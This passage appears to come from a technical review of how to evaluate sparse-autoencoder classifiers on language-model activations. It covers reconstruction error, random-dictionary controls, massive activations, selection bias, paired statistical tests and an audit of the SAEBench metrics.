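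Better reconstruction doesn't reliably improve classification either. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual activation functions with a trainable one and got better reconstructions at the same sparsity. They tested classifiers on the latents mainly to check that the change hadn't made classification worse. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) found that a TopK SAE reconstructed activations slightly better than PCA but was worse at predicting an image classifier's mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.726 against 0.766.

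PCA is also a useful control for the probe on $\hat h$. A researcher can compress $h$ with PCA until the reconstruction error matches the SAE's, then train a probe on the result. If both probes lose the same amount of AUROC, the loss comes from compressing the activation by that much. If only the probe on $\hat h$ loses AUROC, the loss comes from which information this particular SAE keeps.

### Classifying from the error alone

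For a linear probe that has already been trained on $h$, the split between reconstruction and error is exact. Its score is

$$w^\top h + c = w^\top \hat h + w^\top e + c$$

so each text's score divides into a part from $\hat h$ and a part from $e$. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applied this split to a published probe and found that the reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's margin, the amount by which it favours one class. The other 74% was in the error. Removing the latents most aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction, but almost none on the raw activation.

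This seems to conflict with the tiny loss that Smith and colleagues found on familiar prompts, but the models, tasks and methods differ. Smith and colleagues trained a new probe on the reconstructions, which could use whatever evidence the SAE had kept. The 26% figure applies to a probe whose direction was chosen without regard to the SAE. It shows that latents explain that probe poorly, but a new probe on $\hat h$ might still classify well.

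In Anthropic's 2024 report on bioweapons prompts, Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on $e$ alone. It performed about as well as classifiers trained on latents or on raw activations. They did not investigate why, but they suggested shrinkage as a possible cause.

Shrinkage comes from the L1 penalty in SAE training. Take a single latent whose true value is $a$. If it doesn't overlap with any other, training chooses the $z$ that minimises

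$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

which gives $z = a - \lambda/2$ whenever $a$ is above $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a true value of 4 becomes 3.5 and a true value of 10 becomes 9.5. In both cases the error contains the missing 0.5 along the latent's direction. A classifier on $e$ can then tell that the latent is on, even though the SAE has found the latent and represents it well.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that shrinkage can also be very uneven. In one of its examples, two features that share dimensions of the activation with others shrink from their true values of 1.0 and 0.8 to 0.2 and 0, while another feature keeps its value of 0.5. If this happens in language models, the reconstruction error could contain most of a concept.

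Shrinkage is one plausible explanation. Another is that the error contains concepts the dictionary lacks, and a third is that a prompt's topic affects so many directions that almost any large part of the activation reveals it. The error isn't random noise, since *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation predicts 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's size. But this is weak evidence that the error separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

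One could test the shrinkage explanation by keeping the same latents active and recomputing their values by least squares. This removes shrinkage, because the new error has no component along any active latent's direction. If a classifier on the new error did much worse than one on the original error, what remained of the active latents probably carried the signal, but if it did just as well, the signal must be somewhere else.

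Bricken and colleagues also combined latents with the error by training a logistic regression on $e$ and giving its predicted probability to the latent classifier as one extra input. Where latents alone did worse than raw activations, this closed the gap, so the error evidently held useful information that the latent classifier lacked. Anyone repeating this should compute the extra input for each training example with a regression that was not fitted to that example. Otherwise, the extra input will be more reliable in training than on new prompts, and the final classifier will give it too much weight.

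### The autoencoder's own training data

An SAE classifier depends on more data than its labelled examples. If someone trains an SAE on 10 million biology texts and then a classifier on 500 labelled prompts, the biology texts help determine which latents exist, but they have no effect on a linear probe trained on the same 500 prompts.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic added extra biology text to their SAE's training data, and the classifier on latents improved on every test set except the human-written one. The added text was synthetic, so the SAE may have learned the style of synthetic biology prompts as well as their subject, which would explain why the improvement appeared only on synthetic tests. Alternatively, classifying the human-written prompts may have depended less on biology latents.

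Bricken and colleagues found that latent classifiers did better when the SAE's training text and the classifier's prompts both used the language model's own tags for human and assistant turns. A mismatch could make an SAE look worse than it is. The tags also affected the probe on raw activations, so a fair comparison uses the correct tags for both.

Tillman and Mossing avoided the problem of domain data by training their SAE only on general text and ordinary chat conversations. The SAE still used far more text than the linear probe did, but its advantage could not come from extra examples of harassment or violence collected for the classification tasks.

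If an SAE does use text from the task's domain, three comparisons separate the possible sources of a gain:

- A general SAE against a linear probe on $h$ shows what a dictionary adds without domain text.
- A domain SAE against a general SAE trained on the same number of tokens shows what the domain text adds.
- A domain SAE against a raw-activation method that uses the same unlabelled text shows whether the SAE is a good way to use that text.

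A raw-activation method can use the extra text in several ways. The simplest is to run PCA on the unlabelled activations and train the probe on the leading directions. Another is self-training, in which a probe labels the unlabelled texts and a second probe learns from the original examples plus the new ones that received confident labels. Self-training can amplify the first probe's mistakes, so the researcher should check on validation data that it helps.

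Training an SAE on more unlabelled data does not always improve its latents. On artificial activations with 100 known concepts, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that a classical dictionary learning method recovered the concepts almost perfectly with 1,000 examples, as its average correlation with the true concepts rose from about 0.5 to 0.98. SAEs did not improve in the same way, and classifiers on their latents performed worse than linear probes at every amount of data tested. A raw-activation method might therefore make better use of the domain text than the SAE.

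The researcher should also keep test prompts, even unlabeled ones, out of the SAE's training text. An SAE trained on a test prompt can learn a latent that responds to that prompt's unusual wording, and so reconstruct the prompt better than it would a new one. The linear probe isn't trained on the test prompts, so the SAE classifier would have an advantage that disappears on new prompts.

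## Random and untrained dictionaries as controls

A random dictionary keeps an SAE classifier's wide layer of thresholded latents but replaces the learned directions with random ones. If a classifier on 16,384 random latents scores as well as one on 16,384 trained latents, SAE training added nothing to the score, even if both beat a linear probe.

To build this control for the spam classifier, a researcher replaces each row of the encoder matrix with a random direction, then sets the thresholds so that about 408 latents still fire on each token. Pooling, the selection rule, $k$ and the penalty search stay the same. The researcher has to use the labels to select latents again, because latent 5,000 in the random dictionary is unrelated to latent 5,000 in the trained one.

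The control needs a random encoder because a classifier on latents never uses the decoder. Some published controls randomise the decoder but train the encoder, so they remove less of the learning than their names suggest.

### Why random directions classify well

Suppose an activation has 2,304 coordinates, as in Gemma 2 2B. Two classes differ by four standard deviations along one direction, and activations vary equally in every direction. With plenty of training data, a linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.998. A classifier that combines $k$ random directions, without thresholds, keeps about $\sqrt{k/2304}$ of the gap between the classes, so

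$$\mathrm{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\frac{k}{2304}}\right)$$

| Random directions used | Share of the gap kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1, picked blindly | 2% | 0.52 |
| The best 1 of 73,728 | 9% | 0.60 |
| 1,024 combined | 67% | 0.97 |
| 2,304 combined | 100% | 0.998 |

In the last row, the random directions span the whole space, so a weighted sum of them can reproduce any linear probe. Thresholds destroy some of this information, but a random dictionary with tens of thousands of latents should keep enough for a regression on all of them to do well on most tasks that a linear probe can solve.

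Single random latents can also do better than the table suggests, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If the gap and nearly all the variation lay within 100 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would keep about 40% of the gap and have an AUROC of about 0.87. Its overlap with the difference between the classes would be due to luck rather than overfitting, so the direction would also work on new examples from the same source.

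An AUROC above 0.5 therefore shows that the activations contain information about the label, which a linear probe would also have shown, but not that the SAE found a meaningful latent.

### Three partly random autoencoders

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, published at ICML in 2026, compares ordinary SAEs with three baselines that keep part of the SAE at or near its random starting values.

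| Baseline | What stays random | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | Every decoder direction | The whole encoder |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Decoder directions, to within a cosine of 0.8 of their starting values | The whole encoder, and decoder directions within that limit |
| Frozen Encoder | Every encoder direction | The thresholds and the decoder |

In the main experiments, each baseline has 73,728 latents, uses layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and receives the same 500 million tokens in the same order as the ordinary SAE. The researchers drew random directions either uniformly or from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. The second method puts more latents along directions in which activations vary a lot. For each baseline, they used whichever method worked better.

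The Soft-Frozen Decoder came from the observation that an ordinary SAE explained 80% of the variance in the activations after 5% of its training steps, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its decoder directions had barely moved. The researchers suspected that SAEs reduce their reconstruction error mostly by making small adjustments to random directions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can seem to have converged while SAEs from different random seeds are hardly more alike than random dictionaries are. How well an SAE compares with a random dictionary may therefore depend on how long it trained.

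### Trained against random

These are the scores for BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, with an L0 of 160:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Frozen Decoder | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one selected latent | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Accuracy with five selected latents | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
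| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |

The accuracies are averages over tasks such as identifying a person's profession or a text's language, and guessing would give 0.5. The causal editing score measures whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there. The paper also reports a test in which one language model described each latent and a second used the description to predict which passages activate it. These predictions were about 87% accurate for the Soft-Frozen Decoder and 90% for the trained SAE.

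The paper concludes that its baselines match trained SAEs, but it cites scores from two different baselines. The Frozen Decoder scores 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scores 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on both measures, so picking the best baseline for each makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them is.

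The Frozen Decoder is also a weak test of whether random latents are useful for classification. Its decoder directions are random, but its encoder has about 170 million trained weights, and training can make the latents fire on useful patterns.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder leaves even more room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any other direction that training favours, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The paper calculates that a feature is almost certain to lie outside the reach of every latent. This rules out latents that point almost exactly at the feature, but a latent can detect a feature without being that closely aligned with it. In the four-standard-deviation example, a cosine of 0.6 gives an AUROC of 0.96. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the one-latent accuracy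 only from 0.659 to 0.637, but the tighter limit still allows a cosine of 0.31 to another direction.

The Frozen Encoder is the closest of the three to the control a classifier needs. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the version with uniformly drawn directions scored 0.05 to 0.12 below trained SAEs with one latent, and 0.08 to 0.12 below with five. In the table, this version achieves 62% of the trained SAE's one-latent advantage over guessing. Random directions and label-based selection can therefore produce much of a sparse classifier's score, but SAE training still improves it. Across all the baselines, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 one-latent comparisons, despite only three seeds for each.

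The paper presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves. This criticism is sound, because someone who saw only an accuracy of 0.69 could not tell whether it came from a trained dictionary or one with random decoder directions. The stronger claim that training an SAE makes no difference is inconsistent with the paper's own numbers.

A random control can also be too weak. On Llama, one JumpReLU version of the Frozen Decoder explained none of the variance and scored 0.500 with both one and five latents, so any working SAE would have beaten it. Researchers should check that the random dictionary's latents fire at sensible rates and try more than one method of sampling its directions.

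### Known features that the autoencoders missed

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tests SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which are active in each example. Each SAE has 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its settings match the data.

In the more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one in 16 examples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones.

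When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK recovered three. The features could therefore be found, but the other types of SAE reached a similar-looking reconstruction without finding them. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where its partly random versions were again competitive with the trained one.

The results for rare features matter most for monitoring. If requests for help with a particular weapon are rare in the SAE's training text, the dictionary may have no latent for them, and a classifier would have to detect them by combining latents for other concepts. However, the artificial features were independent of one another, while a real dangerous request also involves many related, more common topics that an SAE may represent well.

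### Massive activations

Some directions in the residual stream have very high variance but contain almost no information about the text's content. Massive activations, for example, are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first, and they depend little on the input. In many models, much of the attention goes to these tokens, and the model relies on this behaviour.

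*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a November 2026 study of ten models, finds that because of these values, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most. For eight of the models, the researchers trained probes on the average activation over a text's first 64 tokens. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topic of news articles and the emotion in short messages. These are the average accuracies over the four tasks, where guessing would give about 35%:

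| Probe input | GPT-2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 80.0% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| Activation without PC1 | 80.0% | 86.3% | 86.6% | 84.3% |
| PC1 alone | 38.2% | 38.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% |
| 20 random active latents | 47.8% | 46.7% | 47.1% | 47.0% |
| 20 latents selected with labels | 75.1% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 78.2% |

In Qwen, PC1 accounts for 99.9% of the variance, but a probe on PC1 does barely better than guessing, and removing PC1 leaves accuracy essentially unchanged. The language model depends heavily on PC1, since replacing it with its average value raised Qwen's next-token loss from 2.58 to 8.44.

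When the first principal component (PC1) of a model's activations holds most of their variance, explained variance mostly measures how well an SAE rebuilds PC1. One SAE for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. An SAE could therefore beat a random dictionary on explained variance without being any more useful to a classifier.

The 20 random latents come from a trained SAE, so they aren't a random dictionary. Comparing them with the 20 latents selected using labels shows how much that selection helps. The random latents are about 12 percentage points better than guessing, and the selected ones are about 43 points better. To measure what SAE training contributes, the researchers would also have needed 20 latents selected with labels from a random dictionary. The full activation beats the 20 selected latents by about six points, and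 100 selected latents by more than two.

Massive activations can also make some trained latents nearly as arbitrary as random ones. The researchers ranked latents by how much the language model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from another random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Several latents that each point partly along PC1 can together reconstruct it if their other components cancel. TopK doesn't penalise large latent values, so many combinations work equally well, and each training run learns a different one.

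This instability hardly affects classifiers that use labels to select latents. When the researchers removed PC1 before training the SAE, average accuracy with 20 selected latents changed by less than one percentage point in every model. The instability would matter to someone who picked latents by their effect on the language model and expected them to represent concepts.

This problem affects a random dictionary more than a trained SAE. A random direction overlaps with PC1 about as much as with any other direction, so in a model like Qwen almost all the variance in its output would come from PC1 and be unrelated to the label. A trained SAE can confine PC1 to a small group of latents. Removing PC1 before applying either dictionary would show whether the trained one has any other advantage.

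### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained SAEs in the usual way, but on activations from Pythia models with random weights. The two controls remove different kinds of learning:

| | Trained dictionary | Random dictionary |
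|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | The usual SAE classifier | Removes what SAE training adds |
| Untrained transformer | Removes what the language model learned | Leaves only the text and the architecture |

Heap and colleagues tested models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some had their original random weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. In a further control, a token got a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the input no longer identified the token.

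For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents and then used them to judge whether marked tokens activated each latent. On the largest model, the AUROC of these judgements was similar for trained and untrained transformers, while the control with changing embeddings stayed near 0.5. On the smallest models, the untrained transformers scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

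An untrained transformer can give an SAE something to find because text is already sparse: any one word or topic is absent from most passages. If an activation is a sum of a few directions plus noise, $h = Dz + \varepsilon$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wh = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

Applying $W$ to $Dz$ leaves the sparse $z$ unchanged and replaces the directions $D$ with $WD$. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks could make unstructured inputs look sparser, so some of the structure may come from the architecture.

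Another measurement did separate trained from untrained models. In trained transformers, latents responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while latents in untrained ones mostly kept responding to one or a few. A classifier on the untrained model's latents would therefore be close to a bag-of-words classifier. If an SAE classifier on a trained model scores no better than one on an untrained model, the task can probably be done from vocabulary alone, though a word-count classifier could show this with far less compute. Heap and colleagues didn't train classifiers for properties of texts, so their results don't show how much the scores would differ between trained and untrained models.

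### The case for trained dictionaries

Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* defended SAEs against this result. One argued that the scores are similar because of single-token latents, since "fires on this word" is an easy description to write and check. Another pointed out that Anthropic ran a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Anthropic also found many single-token latents but could make little sense of the others, and concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does. Heap and colleagues largely agree, and say that their results reveal a limit of the scores but don't show that SAEs on trained models fail to find meaningful features.

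The defence explains why descriptions score well on untrained models. It doesn't address the random-dictionary experiments, in which the language model was trained and only part of the SAE was random.

Stronger evidence for learned directions comes from Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. Their task is to find the counterpart of an item in another system, such as the same theorem written for two different proof checkers. They average each item's latents over its tokens and rank candidates by cosine similarity. Before that, they multiply latent $i$ by a rarity weight,

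$$\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1+n_i}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $n_i$ the number on which the latent fires. A latent that fires on everything gets a weight of zero.

The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks for Gemma 2 9B. A search scores 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.

| Matching task | Raw activations | Random dictionary, weighted | Trained SAE, unweighted | Trained SAE, weighted |
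|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to HOL Light (theorems) | 0.539 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath (theorems) | 0.210 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Russian to English (terms) | 0.644 | 0.542 | 0.252 | 0.765 |
| NELL to DBpedia (categories) | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.976 |

The random dictionary has the same width and sparsity as the trained one, but it did worse than both raw activations and the trained SAE with rarity weights on every task. Without the weights, the trained SAE usually did worse than raw activations too, so learned directions weren't enough by themselves. Yang and colleagues also tried whitening the raw activations and giving their coordinates rarity weights, but the weighted SAE still did better on most tasks.

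Part of the gap may come from how often latents fire. If the latents of a random dictionary all fire at similar rates, rarity weights can hardly change the ranking, even if the dictionary's average sparsity matches that of the trained one.

Matching uses no labels, which may explain why the gaps in these results are much larger than those in sparse probing. A classifier can use labels to pick the few random latents that happen to help, or to combine many of them into a good direction. Matching weights every latent by a fixed formula, so the latents must already correspond to something relevant. If this explanation is right, trained dictionaries should have their largest advantage over random ones when labelled examples are scarce. Repeating the random-dictionary control at several training-set sizes would test this.

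## Model selection, tuning effort and statistical error

A researcher can choose good baselines and still report an improvement that isn't real. Public SAE collections offer many dictionary widths, sparsity levels and layers, and the researcher also chooses the latents and the value of $k$. If the researcher scores every combination on the test set and reports the best one, that score will usually be too high, because the best combination did well on those examples partly by chance.

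### The best of thirty classifiers

Suppose a researcher trains 30 SAE spam classifiers, using three widths, two sparsity levels and five values of $k$. Each has a true AUROC of 0.90, which is what it would score on an unlimited supply of new emails. On a test set of 500 spam and 500 ordinary emails, each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected best score is

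$$0.90 + 0.01\,m_{30} \approx 0.92$$

where $m_{30} \approx 2.04$ is the expected largest value among 30 draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly with the number of draws, from 1.54 for 10 to 2.51 for 100.

Suppose a linear probe has a true AUROC of 0.91 and the researcher tests it once. The probe is better than all 30 SAE classifiers, but the highest score among them would still exceed the probe's score about 82% of the time.

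Real errors are correlated, because all 30 classifiers score the same emails and an unusually confusing one hurts most of them. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the expected best score becomes

$$0.90 + 0.01\,m_{30}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, this is 0.909. The effect is less than half as large, but it still matters because many gaps in this field are about 0.01.

Small test sets make the problem worse. With 100 emails, the standard error is about 0.03, and some of the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected have only 100 test examples. Choosing a single latent by its test score is even riskier. If 16,384 latents were all useless and their errors were independent, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.73 on 100 emails split evenly between the two classes. Real latents overlap and many rarely fire, so the actual figure would be lower.

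### Choosing before testing

The main remedy is to choose the classifier on validation data and use the test set once. In the example with independent errors, the chosen classifier's expected test AUROC is then 0.90, the correct value. Its validation score is still about 0.92, which is too high to report as the result.

If there are too few examples for separate validation and test sets, nested cross-validation can help. An outer loop holds out each part of the data in turn for testing, and an inner loop splits the remainder to choose the width, latents, $k$ and penalty. Different outer rounds may choose different SAEs, so the average score measures the selection procedure rather than any one classifier.

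Validation data can be a poor guide to model selection when they don't resemble the test data. For flipped labels and shifted test sets, Kantamneni and colleagues therefore fixed one SAE probe in advance. This prevents selection bias, but the result depends heavily on which SAE they fixed. A researcher could instead fix a selection rule, such as choosing the configuration with the best average performance on other tasks. If the training data come from several sources, the researcher could leave out one source at a time and choose the configuration that does best on the omitted sources, which is closer to the real problem of classifying data from a new source. A small labelled sample from the new source is better still, provided both the SAE probes and the baselines can use it for tuning and none of it appears in the final test.

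### Equal effort on both sides

A fair report lists how many configurations the researcher tried for the SAE and for the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 50 for the baselines (ten settings for each of five methods) and 60 for the SAE probes (ten penalty values for each of six probes). These totals are close, but the SAE total leaves out the earlier search over all the available SAEs.

Trying the same number of settings for each method doesn't guarantee equal tuning. Ten nearly identical penalties cover far less than ten spread from very weak to very strong. The choice of layer can also matter more than the penalty. One example comes from CLaS-Bench, which tests steering a model to answer in a chosen language. With the selected settings, difference-in-means scored 84.5 on the residual stream at layer 20 and 42.3 on SAE latents at layer 25. Because the available layers and the selection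 differed, Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone. Uneven tuning can therefore make SAEs look worse as easily as it can make them look better.

Human effort is harder to count. If a team spends a month trying pooling rules and thresholds for its SAE classifier but runs logistic regression with default settings, the SAE classifier has an advantage, even if the final table compares only one classifier with one baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that SAE probes might outperform their baselines with further optimisation, but say the baselines should then get equivalent effort.

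### Paired comparisons

Two classifiers tested on the same emails share much of their error, and a paired comparison removes the shared part. If $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard errors of their AUROCs and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

If two classifiers' scores each have a standard error of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is 0.0045. Ignoring the correlation would give 0.014. Accounting for it makes a lead of 0.01 about 2.2 standard errors instead of 0.7, so the same data give much stronger evidence of a difference.

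A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two classifiers' scores without a formula. The researcher draws emails from the test set at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, then scores both classifiers on it and records the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences gives an approximate 95% interval for the true difference. If many emails come from the same spam campaign, the researcher should draw whole campaigns instead of single emails, because near-copies aren't independent evidence.

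This interval accounts only for the choice of test emails. Retraining the SAE from another random seed, or the classifier on another sample of training emails, might change the result. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), which compares training methods for image encoders, has a useful design for this. It trains five probes on each of four encoders, averages the five results for each encoder, chooses settings by validation accuracy and then reports test accuracy. For SAEs, four training seeds with five probe runs each would count as four independent results, not 20. Logistic regression trained to convergence gives the same weights from any starting point, so repeating it is informative only if the training examples or the split change.

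A claim about SAE classifiers in general also needs a comparison across datasets. The simplest method is to take the difference between the SAE classifier and the baseline on each dataset and test whether the average differs from zero. Related datasets should count for less. For instance, 21 of the 113 tasks involve detecting a particular two-word phrase, such as "credit card" or "side effects", and an SAE that does well on one may do well on most of them.

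Win counts also need intervals. In the pooling experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes won on nine of 46 datasets against last-token baselines, and on four when attention probes were added to the baselines. The 95% interval for four wins out of 46 runs from about 3% to 20%. If those four were all among the original nine, only five datasets changed. If both directions were equally likely, five changes would all go the same way one time in 16. The drop is consistent with pooling having caused most of the wins, but the counts alone are fairly weak evidence for that.

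In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) use paired tests to study how much text an SAE needs. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 25 million tokens and compared each with an SAE that had the same settings but was trained on 500 million. The larger amount raised the accuracy of the best single latent by an average of 0.016 for ReLU SAEs (p = 0.005) and lowered it by 0.036 for BatchTopK SAEs (p = 0.050).

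The larger effect, for BatchTopK, has weaker evidence because only four configurations were compared, against twelve for ReLU. There were also 96 tests in total, across several metrics and amounts of data, so about five would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if nothing differed.

### An audit of SAEBench

SAEBench is the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs. In May 2026, one of its developers published an audit of it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checks six of its metrics in three ways:

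- **Repeatability.** Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any variation came from the metric.
- **Separation.** Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly during training, to see whether their scores improved and whether different SAEs stayed apart.
- **Validity.** On artificial activations with known features, Chanin tested whether SAEs that recovered the features better also scored higher.

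Two of the metrics are versions of sparse probing. The original uses five datasets. The newer one, sae-probes, uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues and chooses the L1 penalty by cross-validation. Two others measure the effect of switching off selected latents. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) measures whether this removes a bias from a probe, such as using gender to predict profession. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether it damages the probe for one class without damaging the probes for other classes.

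| Metric | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality | Score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.008 | not tested | rises |
| Sparse probing | 0.012 (5 latents) | 0.49 to 0.87 (16 latents) | rises |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.65 | falls for two of four SAEs |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.086 | −0.64 | falls |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.039 | −0.03 | rises |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.039 | 0.60 | falls |

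The smallest reliable difference applies when someone scores two SAEs once each. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five repeats, it is

$$t_{0.025,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The multiplier is larger than the usual 2.77 because five repeats give only a rough estimate of $s$. Averaging over $S$ seeds for each SAE changes the threshold to $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\;s\sqrt{2/S}$, which is about $2.3s$ for three seeds and $1.5s$ for five. Chanin gives smaller, rounded values of $1.6s$ and $1.0s$.

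SCR and TPP failed. With 500 latents, SAEs trained for longer scored lower on both. On the artificial data, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR with 10 latents. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the six. Its scores varied little between repeats, and the differences between four very different SAEs were five to seven times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints. Chanin attributes this to the larger number of datasets and the cross-validated penalty. Both explanations are plausible, since averaging over more tasks reduces noise and tuning the penalty makes each score less arbitrary, but the audit doesn't test them separately.

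Even sae-probes distinguished only weakly between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. With five latents, the version accounted for 25% of the variation in scores, the training seed for 9% and changes between checkpoints for 66%. Noise alone would give the version a share above 20% less than 0.1% of the time, so sae-probes did detect a difference. The same version scored best for all three seeds with five latents, but with 16 latents a different version scored best for each seed, which would happen 38% of the time by chance.

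Someone who trains each version once and picks the one with the highest score could easily be choosing one that scored well because of its random seed. The 0.008 threshold doesn't rule this out, because it accounts only for the randomness in scoring a finished SAE.

### Beating another autoencoder

Kantamneni and colleagues used the same 113 datasets to test whether newer SAE designs make better classifiers. They compared eight architectures released between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents. For each architecture, they averaged test AUROC over the datasets at every available L0 and kept the best average. Newer architectures did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

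With only eight architectures, the correlation between release date and score would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so a modest improvement over time could easily go undetected. Choosing each architecture's L0 by test score favours architectures with more versions to choose from, but using the same L0 for all of them can also be unfair. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the true features with 20 active latents and only 23.4% with 50. TopK's rank could depend entirely on which of these settings a study used.

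*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, October 2026) introduced an SAE that applies a learned linear transformation to the activations, then uses the same direction to detect each latent and to reconstruct from it. On 36 sparse-probing tasks from SAEBench, with about 16,000 latents, it beat the other SAEs at both layers tested in Gemma 2 2B. On the 113 datasets, the gains were marginal. With dictionaries twice as large and 40 active latents, a Matryoshka SAE matched it at layer 12 and beat it at layer 20.

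The 36 tasks come from only eight datasets, and Chanin's audit suggests that the broader benchmark is more reliable, so the marginal gain is probably the better guide to new tasks. The comparison is also approximate, because some of the competing SAEs were trained on different text and for different lengths of time, and their sparsity only roughly matched the new SAE's.

Clearly beating every other SAE is not evidence that an SAE beats a linear probe. If an old SAE classifier has an AUROC of 0.88, a new one 0.90 and a linear probe 0.92, the new SAE is a real improvement, but someone who needs a spam filter should still use the probe. The best SAE in *SynthSAEBench* also trailed logistic regression. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which proposes another way to learn a dictionary, measures its improvement over the average and the best of six SAEs. It avoids one source of bias by selecting latents using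 only the training data, but neither of those comparisons includes a probe on raw activations.

Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues include raw activations, and they write that improved SAEs, including their own, have addressed the objections that Kantamneni and colleagues raised. But their raw-activation baseline uses at most 32 of the activation's 2,304 coordinates, chosen by the same rule as the latents, while an ordinary linear probe would use all of them. Limiting both inputs to 32 numbers is a fair way to test which one concentrates a concept in fewer dimensions. It is a very weak baseline for classification, though, because a useful direction in the residual stream is usually spread over far more coordinates.

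## Baselines for claims about interpretability

An SAE classifier that scores slightly below a linear probe may still be worth having, because people can look up what each latent responds to. A large weight on a latent for pathogens tells a reader something about the classifier, while a large weight on coordinate 2,071 of the residual stream does not. To find out whether this is a real advantage, researchers need to compare latents with other ways of learning the same things:

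| What someone wants to do | Ways to do it without an SAE |
|---|---|
| Find a flaw in labelled data | Read the texts that a linear probe scores highest, or compare word and punctuation counts between the classes |
| Find an unexpected pattern in many texts | Use semantic search (which retrieves texts by meaning), a topic model or a prompted language model |
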